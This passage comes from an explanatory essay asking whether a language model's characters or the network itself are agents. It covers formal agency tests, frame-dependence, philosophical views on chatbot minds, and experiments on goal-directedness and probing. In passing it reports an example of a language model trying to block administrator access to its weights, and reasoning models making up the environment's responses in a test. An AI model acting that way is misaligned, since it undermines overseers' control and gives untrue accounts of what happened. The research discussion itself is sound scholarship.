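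The same error can affect the agent-device comparison. If an observer of 100 of these stories assumes that the hunter knew where the gold was, the hypothesis that the hunter wants gold gives the choices a negative log-probability of ln 101, or 4.6 nats. With the true environment, every choice is equally good and the same hypothesis gives 69.3 nats, exactly the figure for coin tosses. The error makes random choices look like those of someone who knows where the gold is, but it doesn't especially favour agents, since the rule "open the door with the gold" would appear to fit equally well.

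The adaptation test is hard even to set up, because the experimenter must change the rule that links doors to gold while leaving the hunter's policy free to respond. In a self-written story, the rule and the policy come from the same weights, so retraining alters both. An announcement in the text also alters both, because it informs the hunter and changes what the network is likely to write behind the door. The theorem of Kenton and colleagues assumes that the experimenter can replace any mechanism separately, which isn't possible here.

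### Fixing the world from outside

A program solves these problems by placing the gold before the hunter chooses and reporting what is behind the chosen door. The experimenter can rewrite the program without changing the network, and an observer can calculate what other policies would have achieved. The hunter also needs some way to find out where the gold is, such as a mark or several rounds with the gold in the same place. Otherwise the success rate stays at one half, whatever the hunter wants.

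The program also has to write the result itself. If the network can continue past its own command and generate the program's reply, it is again writing both the character's actions and the environment's responses.

A person can supply the environment as well as a program can, for instance by hiding a real coin under one of two cups and asking the model to pick one. But a person who joins in the story may say there was gold behind whichever door the character chose, and then the choice again makes no difference. A person's replies also vary, so an investigator can't rerun the same conversation with only the character's choice changed and expect the replies to be otherwise identical.

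Corrections from a person don't always prevent self-delusion either. Ortega and colleagues open with an imagined conversation in which a customer asks a fast-food chatbot what is on the menu. The chatbot says cheeseburgers, the customer corrects it to tacos, and it agrees. When the customer asks again, it says cheeseburgers. In their analysis, the customer's sentences are observations and the chatbot's are actions, but the model treats both as evidence about the menu. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that guesses that someone called Maxwell wrote a research paper and then, with that guess in its context, treats it as established.

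The roles can also be reversed, with a person choosing the door and the network running the game. Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, study games in which a chatbot has to keep a secret, such as the word in hangman. Suppose that the conversation so far is compatible with gold behind either door, and the player asks whether it is on the left. If the secret is "left" the answer has to be yes, and if it is "right" the answer has to be no. But a network that sees only the public conversation gives the same distribution of answers in both cases, so it can't be tracking a secret. (It could still be consistent by using the same secret in every game, so the argument really concerns secrets that the network picks afresh.)

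To test this, Baldelli and colleagues stop a game partway through and copy the conversation into several branches. In one branch they ask the model for its secret, and in each of the others they ask whether the secret is a particular word that fits the clues. A model with a fixed secret should confirm only the word it revealed in the first branch. Ordinary chat models failed at every size, as did models that could retrieve notes from external memory. Giving the model a private working memory, which it updates each turn and the player never sees, made its answers consistent.

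Private memory could give Greta a proper environment without a separate game program. The network could write the position of the gold in a private note before she chooses. It would then write her choice from a context without the note, and the result from a context that includes it. Her choice could no longer move the gold, even though a single network would produce both Greta and her surroundings. The tests require the environment to be independent of her choice, but not of the network.

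### Actions as evidence about the character

A network can also use the actions it has written as evidence about who the character is. Suppose the opening text makes the character nine times as likely to be Greta, who opens the marked door 90 per cent of the time, as Otto, who avoids it 90 per cent of the time. If the network happens to write that the character opens the unmarked door, the two become equally probable, because Otto is nine times as likely as Greta to make that choice. After a second such choice, the character is nine times as likely to be Otto as Greta. Two chance draws may therefore lead the network to write a character who steadily avoids the gold for the rest of the text.

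Whether this is a delusion depends on whether anything had already determined who the character was. If someone had asked for Greta, the network has drifted away from her, but if nobody had, the draws helped to create Otto. He may then avoid gold quite consistently, but that doesn't show that an aversion to gold produced his first two choices.

Something like this drift occurs in real models. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of words with a number for each and had them keep a running total as new words came in. When the experimenters put wrong totals into a model's earlier answers, it made more mistakes later, and this happened even in models with more than 200 billion parameters. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the models drift towards a personality that makes errors. A simpler possibility is that they continue whatever pattern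 is in the context, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) found a closer parallel to the slot machines. Gemma2 2B, a small model, became more likely to choose an action the more often that action appeared in its context, even when the reward was low. The 27-billion-parameter version mostly avoided this, but it favoured the best of the few actions it had tried, so it still explored too little.

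### Training on the model's own actions

Ortega and colleagues propose a remedy called counterfactual teaching. The model picks a door and the environment responds to that choice. An expert who knows where the gold is then reveals which door they would have opened, and training raises the probability of that door, so the model learns to imitate the expert without treating its own past choices as the expert's. The method needs an expert available during training, because a recording can't show what would have followed a choice the recorded expert never made. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) reports that later methods for a related problem still require an interactive demonstrator or simulator.

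Douglas and colleagues show that a model can improve without the expert by training on its own attempts. Their game is a padlock with 15 switches, of which ten have the same correct setting in every game and five have a new random one. They first trained a small network on games played by experts who knew the whole code. The network learned that the lock opens once all the switches have been set, so it predicted success even after its own guesses. They then trained it further on its own games, with the failures marked. It largely stopped predicting success after wrong guesses, and a measure of the gap between predicted and true success fell from 1.39 to 0.18. It opened the lock only slightly more often, in 17.1 per cent of games instead of 16.3, because it still had no information about the five random settings.

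They also identify a related problem, in which a model chooses as if someone less competent will make its later choices. In their example, a player picks a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, starting with a heart wins half the time whatever follows, and anything else loses. Among players who choose at random, a quarter of those who start with a diamond win, and half of those who start with a heart do. A model that imitates the winners therefore starts with a heart two times out of three, even though it would always pick two more diamonds and win if it started with a diamond. A character meant to be determined to win could look uncommitted for this reason.

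Training the model on its own winning games corrects this too. With ideal retraining, the model starts with a diamond half the time after one round, two thirds of the time after two, and four fifths after three, as the odds double with each round. Douglas and colleagues prove that the process converges on an optimal policy for games of this general type. They tested it only on small networks and simple games, and left full-scale language models to future work.

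The evidence for larger models is suggestive. Sinha and colleagues found that Qwen3 models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering were unaffected by wrong answers in their history. The training may have shifted these models towards getting the task right rather than continuing the text. But the models' earlier reasoning was also missing from the context, and they didn't refer to their earlier answers. Removing the history also helped models without this training, so the training may not fully explain the result.

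In both of Douglas and colleagues' examples, the rules of the game determine which attempts succeed. If the network writes the results as well, the hunters in its stories will always find gold, and further training on those stories will teach it that any door a hunter opens has gold behind it. Ortega and colleagues warn of this when they say that a model retrained on its own text will only confirm its delusions.

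## Is there a fact about which one is the agent?

None of the three tests can give a result until someone decides what belongs to the system and what belongs to its surroundings. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that a system is or isn't an agent only relative to a set of choices of this kind, which they call a frame. If they are right, nobody can say whether Greta or the network is the agent without first picking a frame.

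Abel and colleagues start from four conditions for agency, taken largely from the philosopher Xabier Barandiaran and his co-authors, and they also cite work by Alvaro Moreno. An agent has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adjusts its actions to pursue that goal. They argue that each condition requires a choice that the system itself doesn't determine. They discuss thermostats, rocks and learning programs rather than characters in text, so applying their argument to Greta is an inference.

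### Four choices

The physicist Niels Bohr pointed out that a stick in someone's hand can count as part of the person or part of the world, depending on what the person is doing with it. The boundary of a software agent can be moved in the same way. Abel and colleagues mention a learning program that includes a neural network and a random-number generator. The boundary can go around the whole program or only the network's last few layers, and some standard quantities, such as the best policy, change with it.

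In Greta's game, the network outputs 0.9 and 0.1, and a separate program then draws "left" or "right". If the boundary excludes that program, the system inside only produces pairs of numbers and never opens a door. If the boundary includes both the program and the opening text, the system opens particular doors and behaves like Greta. If the program is inside but the opening text is outside, as an input, the system is the network, which opens doors for both Greta and Otto. Whether the system is the character or the network therefore depends on which side of the boundary one paragraph of text is on.

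The second condition separates a bird that flaps its wings from a wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it. Abel and colleagues note that in a causal model the source of an action depends on which variables the model includes. Kenton and colleagues admit that the results of their own procedure depend on this too. Their algorithms label a decision's direct effects as decisions if the model includes those effects but not the decision, and label a utility's direct causes as utilities if it includes those causes but not the utility.

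Suppose a player who wants gold chooses which character to send to the doors. She sends Greta while the gold is behind the marked door, and Otto, who avoids the mark, when the program moves it to the unmarked door. Either way, she gets gold nine times out of ten. If the graph includes her choice of character, that choice is the decision, because it responds to the new rule while the way the network turns a name and a mark into a door stays the same. If the graph omits her choice, the rule for opening doors appears to change from 90 per cent marked to 90 per cent unmarked. The algorithms then label the door as the decision, although neither character has learned of the change or adapted to it.

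Which goals a system has also depends on the observer's choice, because any behaviour fits some goal. For example, a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can be described as having that temperature as its goal. An observer therefore needs a rule for which goals count. Whether the network that writes both Greta and Otto has a goal depends on whether "each character gets what they want" counts as one.

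Abel and colleagues quote the engineer Lotfi Zadeh's 1963 remark that every system is adaptive with respect to something. The choice of whether to treat news about the gold as an observation or as a change of rule is an example of this.

### Relative but not arbitrary

Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which is a stronger claim than that agency is relative to them. A passenger's speed depends on whether it is measured against the train or the ground, but everyone who measures it against the ground should get the same figure. Similarly, investigators who agree on the boundary, the variables, the admissible goals and what counts as adaptation should agree on whether Greta is an agent.

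Some frames are also better than others. In the player example, the graph without her choice of character predicts the doors well as long as she is there. But suppose she goes home and leaves Greta in the game. If the program then moves the gold, Greta keeps opening the marked door. The smaller graph gets this wrong, while the graph with the player's choice predicts it correctly because it shows that the network's rule for each character stays the same.

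Two frames can also disagree about labels without either being mistaken. Suppose Greta wants gold to pay off a debt. In a graph that ends with the treasure, gold is the utility. In a larger graph that includes the debt, gold is a means and paying off the debt is the utility, because Greta would stop caring which door hides the gold if she learned that the lender no longer accepted it. The larger graph explains why the smaller one worked while the lender took gold.

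Kenton and colleagues give some rules for choosing variables. A variable should represent something that matters, either as a means of influence or for its own sake. It should be clear how to measure and change both the variable and its mechanism. Its values should cover every possibility without overlapping, and no value of one variable should logically rule out a value of another. These rules exclude many frames but don't select a single one.

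Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame, but they suggest that one could formalise Dennett's intentional stance as a rule to pick whichever frame predicts or explains best. Such a rule would favour different frames for different questions. Greta's character policy is enough to predict which door she opens next, but predicting what happens if someone replaces her opening text with a tax form requires the network.

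### The actor and the critic

Kenton and colleagues describe a learning system that contains two agents in a detailed graph and one in a simpler graph. One part of it, the critic, estimates the reward for each possible action. Another part, the actor, picks an action on the critic's advice. The action affects the state of the world, which determines the reward R. The actor's utility is Y, the critic's estimate for the chosen action. The critic's utility is highest when this estimate matches the actual reward:

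W = −(R − Y)²

Suppose the critic estimates 0.8 for the left door and 0.3 for the right. The actor goes left and gets a utility of 0.8. If it finds gold, which is worth 1, the critic's utility is −(1 − 0.8)² = −0.04. If the gold then moves so that the right door is usually better, the critic revises its estimates and the actor follows them. But if an experimenter freezes the estimates, the actor keeps going left, because it responds only to the critic. The algorithms therefore find two agents with different utilities.

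A modeller who keeps only the action, the state and the reward finds a single agent that acts to get reward. Kenton and colleagues say this description is also accurate, though less detailed. They contrast it with a third graph, which is wrong because it contains the detailed variables but doesn't treat the actor as an agent. Anyone who relied on that graph would conclude that the system isn't trying to influence the world or the reward. So modellers have some freedom in choosing the variables, but once they have chosen them, the labels can be right or wrong.

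Unlike the actor and the critic, the network and Greta can't appear side by side in one graph as two agents. This rules out describing them as a predictor and a treasure hunter in close-up and as one door-opening system from further away. An experimenter can change the actor and leave the critic alone, but Greta's policy is part of the network's function. If the network gives the marked door a probability of 0.9 after her opening text, her policy can't give it 0.5. A graph with one variable for the network's function and another for Greta's policy would therefore break the rule that no value of one variable may rule out a value of another.

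The change of scale also differs, because the simpler graph of the actor and critic leaves out details of the same events, while going from Greta to the network adds new events, such as Otto's choices and everything the network writes about tax. The combination of Greta and Otto may have no goal, unlike the actor and critic, which together pursue reward. Some methods for training language models use a separate critic, and the example applies directly to them, but the actor is then the network, and Greta doesn't appear in the graph.

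### Is Greta definite enough to test?

Greta's policy consists of exact numbers once the opening text is fixed, but it is unclear which texts are about the same Greta. If one opening gives the marked door 90 per cent and a paraphrase gives it 70, the investigator has to decide whether they describe one character or two.

Biehl (2018) discusses a general version of this question in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* and calls it the problem of identity. He defines an agent as a distinguished entity that perceives, acts and pursues goals within a larger system. One therefore has to say which parts of the system make up one entity before asking about its goals.

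One of Biehl's main examples is the glider from the Game of Life, which remains the same glider as it moves to new cells and can appear in one run of the game but not in another. Living things also replace the molecules they are made of. He argues that a definition of entities must not exclude anything that some agents do. A fixed list of variables is the same in every run, so he looks for entities among patterns of values instead.

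Greta is like the glider in this respect. She occupies new tokens as the story continues, and most texts don't contain her. But the causal graphs in the adaptation test and MEG include the variable "the door she opens" in every run. In a freely written story, she might turn back or die on the first page, and that variable would have no value. Greta's game avoids the problem because the text always continues until she opens a door.

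Biehl proposes that a pattern is an entity if every part of it makes the other parts more probable. Half a soap bubble is much rarer than a whole one, and an arm rarely turns up without a body. To measure this for a pattern x, one splits it into parts x_b in every possible way and finds the split with the lowest value:

ι(x) = min ln [ P(x) / Π P(x_b) ]

The pattern is an entity if ι is above zero. Suppose that half the stories in a collection are about Greta and half are about Otto, and that each contains a name and two choices of door. Greta opens the marked door with probability 0.9 each time, and Otto with probability 0.1. The pattern "Greta, marked, marked" then has probability 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.405. The lowest value comes from splitting off one choice, which has probability 0.5 on its own, from the rest, which has probability 0.45:

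ι = ln [0.405 / (0.45 × 0.5)] = ln 1.8 = 0.59

So Greta's name forms an entity with her own choices but not with Otto's typical choices, since ι is about −3.7 for "Greta, unmarked, unmarked".

If every story in the collection is about Greta, the name has probability 1, her choices are independent of each other, and ι is zero for every pattern. Holding the opening text fixed, as the definition of a character policy requires, therefore removes the variation that made Greta stand out. The network's weights are also identical in every story, so they have probability 1 and ι is zero for them too. To count the network as an entity, an investigator would have to consider other networks that training might have produced. So what counts as a single entity also depends on the frame.

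Even a clearly positive result would only make Greta a candidate for agency. Biehl notes that soap bubbles also pass the test, and the parts of a weather report presumably make each other more probable too. His thesis doesn't define goal-directedness. He also says computing the measure for large systems is infeasible without major approximations.

### Realism and illusionism about characters

A text can consistently read as though someone wants gold even if no one does. In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) use "illusionism" for the view that characters don't exist and users only project them onto the text, which they attribute to the philosopher Jonathan Birch. In the passage they quote, Birch points out that one step of a conversation might run in a data centre in Vancouver, the next in Virginia and the next in Texas.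 He argues that only the written record connects these steps, so no companion with a continuous mind is present throughout. He compares the impression of such a companion to seeing intentions in an animation of moving triangles.

Keeling and Street defend realism, the view that characters exist and have beliefs, desires and intentions. They argue that the character emerges in the conversation between the model and the user, not inside the model, where Birch looks for it. On this view, a different copy of the model can continue the same character, much as a series of men become the Dread Pirate Roberts in *The Princess Bride*.

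Identical copies have the same policy, so Birch's point matters to the formal tests only when a service sends some messages to a larger model and others to a smaller one. Greta might then open the marked door 90 per cent of the time under one model and 70 per cent under the other, so her policy would change even though nothing in the story caused it to.

Keeling and Street argue that characters have minds by relying on Dennett's idea of a real pattern, and also cite Goldstein and Lederman's interpretationist guide to what ChatGPT wants. On this view, something has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it is the most efficient way to predict its behaviour accurately and robustly. Keeling and Street assume this view without defending it, and take no position on whether characters are conscious.

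Not every character meets their standard. For example, Roberta plays a Ruthless Queen and Callum plays a bard in a game of Dungeons and Dragons. We can predict the game by attributing minds to the queen and the bard, but we can predict it at least as well from Roberta's and Callum's own minds, including their wish to keep up the pretence and their ideas about the characters. This explanation needs two minds instead of four, and it still works when the bard starts talking about the Navier–Stokes equations and Roberta stops the game to complain. Keeling and Street conclude that the queen and the bard don't have minds of their own.

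They think the Assistant is different because there is no player behind it. As evidence, they cite Marks and colleagues, who discuss how post-trained models, outside conversations, behave much as they did after pretraining and produce data files with no recognisable psychology. The character isn't just in the user's head either. In the film *Cast Away*, Chuck befriends a volleyball called Wilson, but a second castaway would have no reason to form the same view of Wilson's personality. Two people predicting a chatbot's behaviour, however, can check their predictions against its replies and correct them in the same way.

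Greta finds gold in 90 per cent of plays whether or not anyone reads the story, so her agency isn't purely the reader's projection, at least as the formal tests define agency. This doesn't show that she has a mind, and Keeling and Street might well agree. They say that a bare instruction such as "You are a pirate" may specify too little for psychology to predict the output any better than the fact that the model continues text. Greta's opening text specifies little more than that she is after gold. They also regard a character the network could write but hasn't yet written as only a potential mind.

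Whether there is a player behind the character is partly an empirical question. Roberta's sense of humour may affect how she plays the queen, and Zhang and colleagues found that a model's caution carries over into its personas. If a few of the network's traits predicted all its characters' behaviour better than the characters' own goals did, the reasoning that ruled out the queen as the agent would rule out the characters too. A single shared habit is far from enough to show this, since Greta and Otto still open different doors.

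### Who holds which view

Keeling and Street agree with janus that the network produces characters without being a mind or an agent itself. MacDermott and colleagues include the characters of language models in their list of agents, but this doesn't commit them to denying that the network is an agent too. Their list also contains football teams and governments, which are made up of other agents, so a character's agency needn't rule out the network's. They suggest measuring an agent's coherence by how similar its goals are from one decision to the next. By that measure, Greta is more coherent than a network that writes both her and Otto.

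The philosopher David Chalmers gives a slightly different answer in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. He argues that we talk to quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, which he identifies with virtual entities tied to the memory of one conversation rather than with the abstract model or the hardware. According to the podcast episode *When we talk to AI, what are we talking to?*, he rejects the old picture of a single machine because language models run on distributed cloud infrastructure. Birch uses much the same fact to argue that there is no lasting companion. An announcement for a lecture by Chalmers calls the virtual entities "at least" quasi-agents, which leaves open whether they are something more.

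A conversation isn't quite the same as a character, because one conversation can contain both Greta and Otto, and the Assistant appears in millions of conversations. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that Chalmers concentrates on the mechanics and leaves out phenomenology, what experience is like from the inside. That omission matters less for the formal tests than for consciousness, because the tests don't depend on experience.

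Goldstein and Levinstein look for a mind in the model itself. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, they ask whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions, and examine both the models' internal representations and their dispositions to act. They argue that the models satisfy key conditions from several philosophical theories of representation. Satisfying those conditions would not by itself make the network the agent, because a network would need to represent the doors and the gold just to write Greta's choices well.

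Another argument is that reinforcement learning makes the network an agent. A chess program that learns by imitating grandmasters will also imitate their mistakes, while one that learns by winning will try to win from every position. Similarly, a language model that learns from rewards may become an agent that uses its ability to simulate people for its own ends. This argument leads to a different prediction about Otto. If rewarding the network for gold only makes it better at writing treasure hunters, Otto will keep avoiding the gold. If he starts to seek it even though his opening text says it is cursed, his character no longer explains what he does.

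Rajcic and Søgaard argue that none of these views could be shown to be objectively right. In their view, a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits a system, and nothing in the system determines what counts as having a goal. They would rather study how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations of many interacting agents.

They are right that a score belongs to a model and a system together. But anyone who scores Greta for gold with the same two doors and the same definition of chance gets the same number, so fit isn't a matter of taste. Their argument also applies to one of their own examples, in which a language model tries to block administrator access to its weights. They list the language model as the agent and the server as its environment, but someone using a different frame could attribute the same goal to the Assistant.

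## What have experiments on language models found?

Experiments on goals and beliefs in language models usually test a model in a single role, such as an assistant with a task, so they show the combined behaviour of the network and one character. None of the five studies below applied the adaptation test, the agent-device comparison or MEG to a language model. They examined related questions about how fully a model uses its abilities to pursue a goal, whether its internal states contain anything like beliefs or plans, and how much of a character's behaviour comes from the underlying model.

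### Does a model do as well as it could?

A low MEG score may mean that a system doesn't pursue a goal, or that it pursues the goal badly. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* corrects for capability by comparing a model's results with the results it could get if it used its abilities to the full:

GD = (R_actual − R_random) / (R_capable − R_random)

The R terms are the average results of the model, a random player, and the best player with the model's capabilities. A score of 1 means the model uses its capabilities fully, 0 means it does no better than chance, and a negative score means it does worse than chance. A score above 1 would mean the experimenters had underestimated the model's capabilities.

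The experiments use toy blocks that the model handles through text commands. In the simplest task, it gets three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall, and has to build the tallest tower it can from two of them. It can measure any block as often as it likes, but each reading is typically off by about a tenth of the block's height. To estimate the model's capability, the experimenters ask it only to find the height of one block, and they record its errors. They then simulate a builder who makes errors of that size and always picks the two blocks that seem tallest.

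Two blocks picked at random from the five have a combined height of 15 cm on average, and the two tallest have 17.5 cm. Suppose the simulated builder averages 17.1 cm and the model 16.4 cm. The model's score is its gain over random choice divided by the simulated builder's gain, or 1.4 / 2.1 = 0.67. Compared with a perfect builder, it would score 1.4 / 2.5 = 0.56, but part of its shortfall from a perfect result comes from poor measuring rather than lack of effort.

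In a harder task, the model divides blocks of known height into two towers as close in height as possible. In another version, it also has to build the towers, while one in five of its actions is replaced with a random one and excerpts from Wikipedia interrupt the work. In the hardest version, it also has to measure the blocks. For each task, the experimenters test the necessary skills separately and use the results to simulate R_capable.

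The study tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, all of which now have successors. Most fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and given the margin of error, they may not have fallen short at all. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, noted that it should probably measure them several times, and used the single readings anyway. Three of those readings were above 10 cm, the upper limit for a block, though the model may not have known the limit.

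High skill also didn't always come with high goal-directedness. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building specified towers, yet they did no better than other models when they also had to choose which towers to build. The experimenters checked whether the longer text explained such drops in performance, and report that it didn't.

The models kept roughly the same ranking across all four tasks. The ranking also matched how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling, except for the Gemini models. This suggests that each model has a stable trait, but the trait could belong to the network or to the Assistant character that the company trained the network to play.

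One small experiment changed Gemini 2.0 Flash's context but not its weights. The experimenters told the model either to "really go for it" or that its answer didn't matter and there was no point in trying. It built better towers when encouraged and worse ones when discouraged, much as one opening text might produce a keener character than another. Even with encouragement, it performed below its ability.

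To apply the correction to a character, an experimenter would have to choose between measuring the network's capabilities and measuring the character's. If the experimenter uses the network's, and the network can read the chalk mark perfectly, R_capable is 1. Greta then scores (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8 for gold, Otto scores −0.8, and the drunkard who opens doors at random scores 0. If the experimenter instead tests capability in character, the drunkard can't read the mark at all, so his R_capable falls to 0.5 and his score is undefined, because it is zero divided by zero.

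The method also assumes that a model understands how the small tasks fit into the large one, and that small tasks need less motivation. It measures only the goal stated in the prompt, so a low score can reflect a rival goal. For example, developers may have trained the model to give short answers and finish promptly, and both habits compete with careful measuring. The experimenters tried reasoning models too, but these often made up the environment's responses, which software was supposed to supply. This made systematic testing difficult, and it is an example of the problem of a network writing its own surroundings.

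### A language model in a maze

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* examines one model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, in more detail. The model reads a text map of a square grid, 7 to 15 cells wide, and moves toward a goal one step at a time. The map shows the whole grid, so the model never has to explore. The behavioural tests covered 300 grids, with ten attempts at each.

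The share of optimal moves fell from 97 per cent on the smallest grids to 79 per cent on the largest. In grids without inner walls every move was optimal, but in the most maze-like ones only 67 per cent were. Rotating or mirroring the grids, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, which suggests that the model wasn't relying on a habit such as preferring to go right.

In one grid, a locked door blocked the way, and the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every attempt. When the experimenters removed the door but left the key, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of attempts, and three quarters of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. Another grid had two equally short paths, one with a useless key on it, and the model collected that key 67 per cent of the time. The experimenters suspect that the model had learned in training to associate keys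 with progress in games.

The locked door comes close to an adaptation test. Removing it changes what the key achieves, and the model then picks up the key 17 per cent of the time, down from 100, so most of the behaviour depends on the key's usefulness. But the model can see on the map that the door is gone, and the rules for moves, keys and doors stay the same. One can therefore represent the change as a new observation, as with the announcement that Greta's gold has moved.

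The remaining 17 per cent serves no goal in the prompt. It could come from the network and appear in any role, in which case Greta would also waste time on keys, or it could be specific to the default assistant. The study tested the model in only one role, so its results can't show which is true.

### Agents as systems with readable beliefs

The maze study also looked inside the model. A formal definition by Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, gives an idea of what to look for there. It applies to a machine whose internal state changes with each input and determines its output. An observer interprets the machine by matching it to a decision problem in which part of the world is hidden, actions affect the world, and some outcomes bring reward. (The technical name is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP.) The interpretation assigns a belief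 ψ(m), a probability distribution over the hidden part of the world, to each internal state m. It has to meet two conditions:

1. When an input moves the machine from state m to state m′, ψ(m′) is the belief that Bayes' rule gives for someone who held ψ(m) and received that input.
2. In every state m, the machine's output is the best action for someone who believes ψ(m).

An agent, on this definition, is a machine together with an interpretation that meets both conditions.

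For example, suppose a machine receives clues about which door hides the gold, and each clue is right four times out of five. The machine keeps a counter n, which goes up by one for every "left" and down by one for every "right". It points to the left door when n is above zero and to the right door otherwise. An observer can read n as the belief that the gold is on the left with probability

4ⁿ / (1 + 4ⁿ)

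This gives 50 per cent at n = 0, 80 per cent at n = 1 and 94 per cent at n = 2. Each "left" multiplies the odds by four, as Bayes' rule requires, and the machine never points to the less likely door. On this reading, the machine is an agent that wants to point at the gold.

The opposite interpretation works just as well. If the observer assumes that the clues are wrong four times out of five, n = 2 means that the gold is probably on the right, and pointing left is the best action for someone who wants to avoid it. The same counter can therefore be interpreted as a simple version of either Greta or Otto. McGregor and colleagues found that behaviour also allows more than one interpretation, since every deterministic policy is best for some goal.

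Biehl and Virgo require beliefs to be consistent but not correct. The stubborn man, who wants gold but trusts only the mark, has a false belief after the program moves the gold, but opening the marked door is still the best action for someone who holds that belief. He would qualify if he always opened the marked door, but he opens the other door one time in ten, and the definition doesn't allow for mistakes.

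The definition also doesn't depend on how a system came about, so a thermostat can qualify regardless of its designers, whereas in the adaptation test it can qualify only because of them. The definition requires only that an interpretation fit, while the agent-device comparison tests whether a goal predicts behavior better than a rule does.

An observer could read a language model's context and stored results as Greta's belief about the gold or as the network's belief about which character is speaking, and both readings might hold at once. Language models can't be expected to do exact Bayesian updating or make perfect choices, so experiments on their internal states use a looser test. They check whether those states contain information that resembles beliefs or plans, and whether the model's actions fit that information.

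### Maps and plans inside the network

Activations are the intermediate vectors that a network computes to make a prediction. To find out what information they contain, experimenters train a probe, a small separate model that predicts some fact from them.

In the maze study, the probe had to classify each cell of the grid as the walker, the goal, a wall or open floor. A non-linear probe was correct about 70 per cent of the time. On grids 11 cells wide, its accuracy was 76 per cent, compared with 39 per cent for a linear probe. The non-linear probe nearly always identified the cells containing the walker and the goal, but it also gave those labels to neighbouring cells, and it was worse at finding walls. Even on the largest grids, its best guess for the goal's position was less than two steps off on average.

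The experimenters then tested whether the model's moves fitted this imprecise decoded map. On average, 82.5 per cent of moves were optimal on the decoded map, and 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded one. One would expect this pattern from a walker with a goal and some false beliefs, and the experimenters conclude that many failures come from poor maps rather than weak pursuit of the goal.

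The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. There are only four possible moves, and in open space two of them often lead towards the goal, so a move that is wrong on the real grid has a fair chance of being right on almost any other map. The 58 per cent figure would be more informative if compared with the figure for randomly distorted maps. The real grid, at about 87 per cent, also predicted the model's moves better than the decoded map did. The experimenters attribute this to the blur and show that the decoded map does better when allowed up to ten candidate positions for the walker and the goal. But allowing so many positions also makes more moves count as optimal.

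They also tried to decode the next ten moves. After the model had reasoned about its choice, a probe predicted the next move correctly 66 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for guessing. Before the reasoning, it was right only 42 per cent of the time, but it predicted longer sequences better than it did afterwards. It got the next five moves all correct in 7 per cent of cases, against 0.1 per cent for guessing. The probe's accuracy in decoding the map fell from 75 per cent before the reasoning to 60 per cent after it. The model seems to represent the whole route roughly at first, and then mainly the next step.

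A probe can find information that the network never uses. To check for this, the experimenters replaced some activations with ones from a grid where the goal or the walker was elsewhere. The model's choices changed only when they replaced the activations in every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text. The experimenters call these tests preliminary and leave open whether the information the probe found affects the model's choices.

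Even a perfect map wouldn't show whose goal the model was pursuing, because a walker avoiding the goal would need the same map. Comparing the model's plans when it plays two different characters would be more informative.

### Can a classifier detect goal-directedness?

Xu and Rivera tried to detect goal-directedness without specifying a goal. They imagine that a policy is either picked at random from all possible policies or picked to be nearly optimal for a random reward function. They train a classifier to estimate the probability p that a policy was picked for a reward function, and define the policy's goal-directedness as p / (1 − p). A policy with p = 0.8 would score 4. In a stricter version, the classifier has to distinguish policies for ordinary rewards from policies for sparse rewards, which are close to zero in most situations and so require planning further ahead.

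For language models, the researchers used an analogy. They trained versions of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on maths problems. In the dense version, every token of a text contributed to the loss, while in the sparse versions only one or ten random tokens did. They then trained a classifier to tell sparse from dense training by looking at the models' activations. The classifier correctly ranked models trained on a different set of maths problems from sparsest to densest: one-token, ten-token, then dense training.

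The classifier detects something that carries over between datasets, but it is doubtful that this is goal-directedness. If the single token is equally likely to be any token in the text, its expected loss equals the average loss over all tokens. Ideal training would then produce the same network in both cases, and the classifier may only detect that one-token training is noisier or has made less progress. The models also predict text in both cases, and one-token training doesn't reward them for distant effects. Xu and Rivera call their evidence preliminary. In a simulated taxi game, they scrambled policies so that the taxi got stuck in loops, and their classifiers rated the scrambled policies about as goal-directed as the originals.

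Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that any probe of this kind can work. They argue that two systems may pursue cheese by different internal means, so a probe that detects the goal in one may miss it in the other. A goal may also be partly outside the system. A mouse that looks for something yellow may be looking for cheese, much as an astronaut on her way to the Evening Star is on her way to Venus. Similarly, a network might represent only "the marked door" while it writes about Greta searching for gold.

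To support their argument, they trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two simple tasks and tested whether a probe could tell from the weights which task each network had learned. The probe did no better than chance. This doesn't refute Xu and Rivera, who used activations rather than weights and compared versions of a single starting network. But Xu and Rivera didn't test their classifier on a model with a different origin, so whether it would work on one remains open.

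### Does the network believe what a character says?

A model playing Charles Darwin in 1882 will say that light travels through an invisible aether, as people then believed. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, looked for signs that the model also represents such claims as true. They used ten historical figures and five typical people of past eras. For each, they collected 120 false claims that the person would have believed and 120 false claims on similar topics that the person would have rejected.

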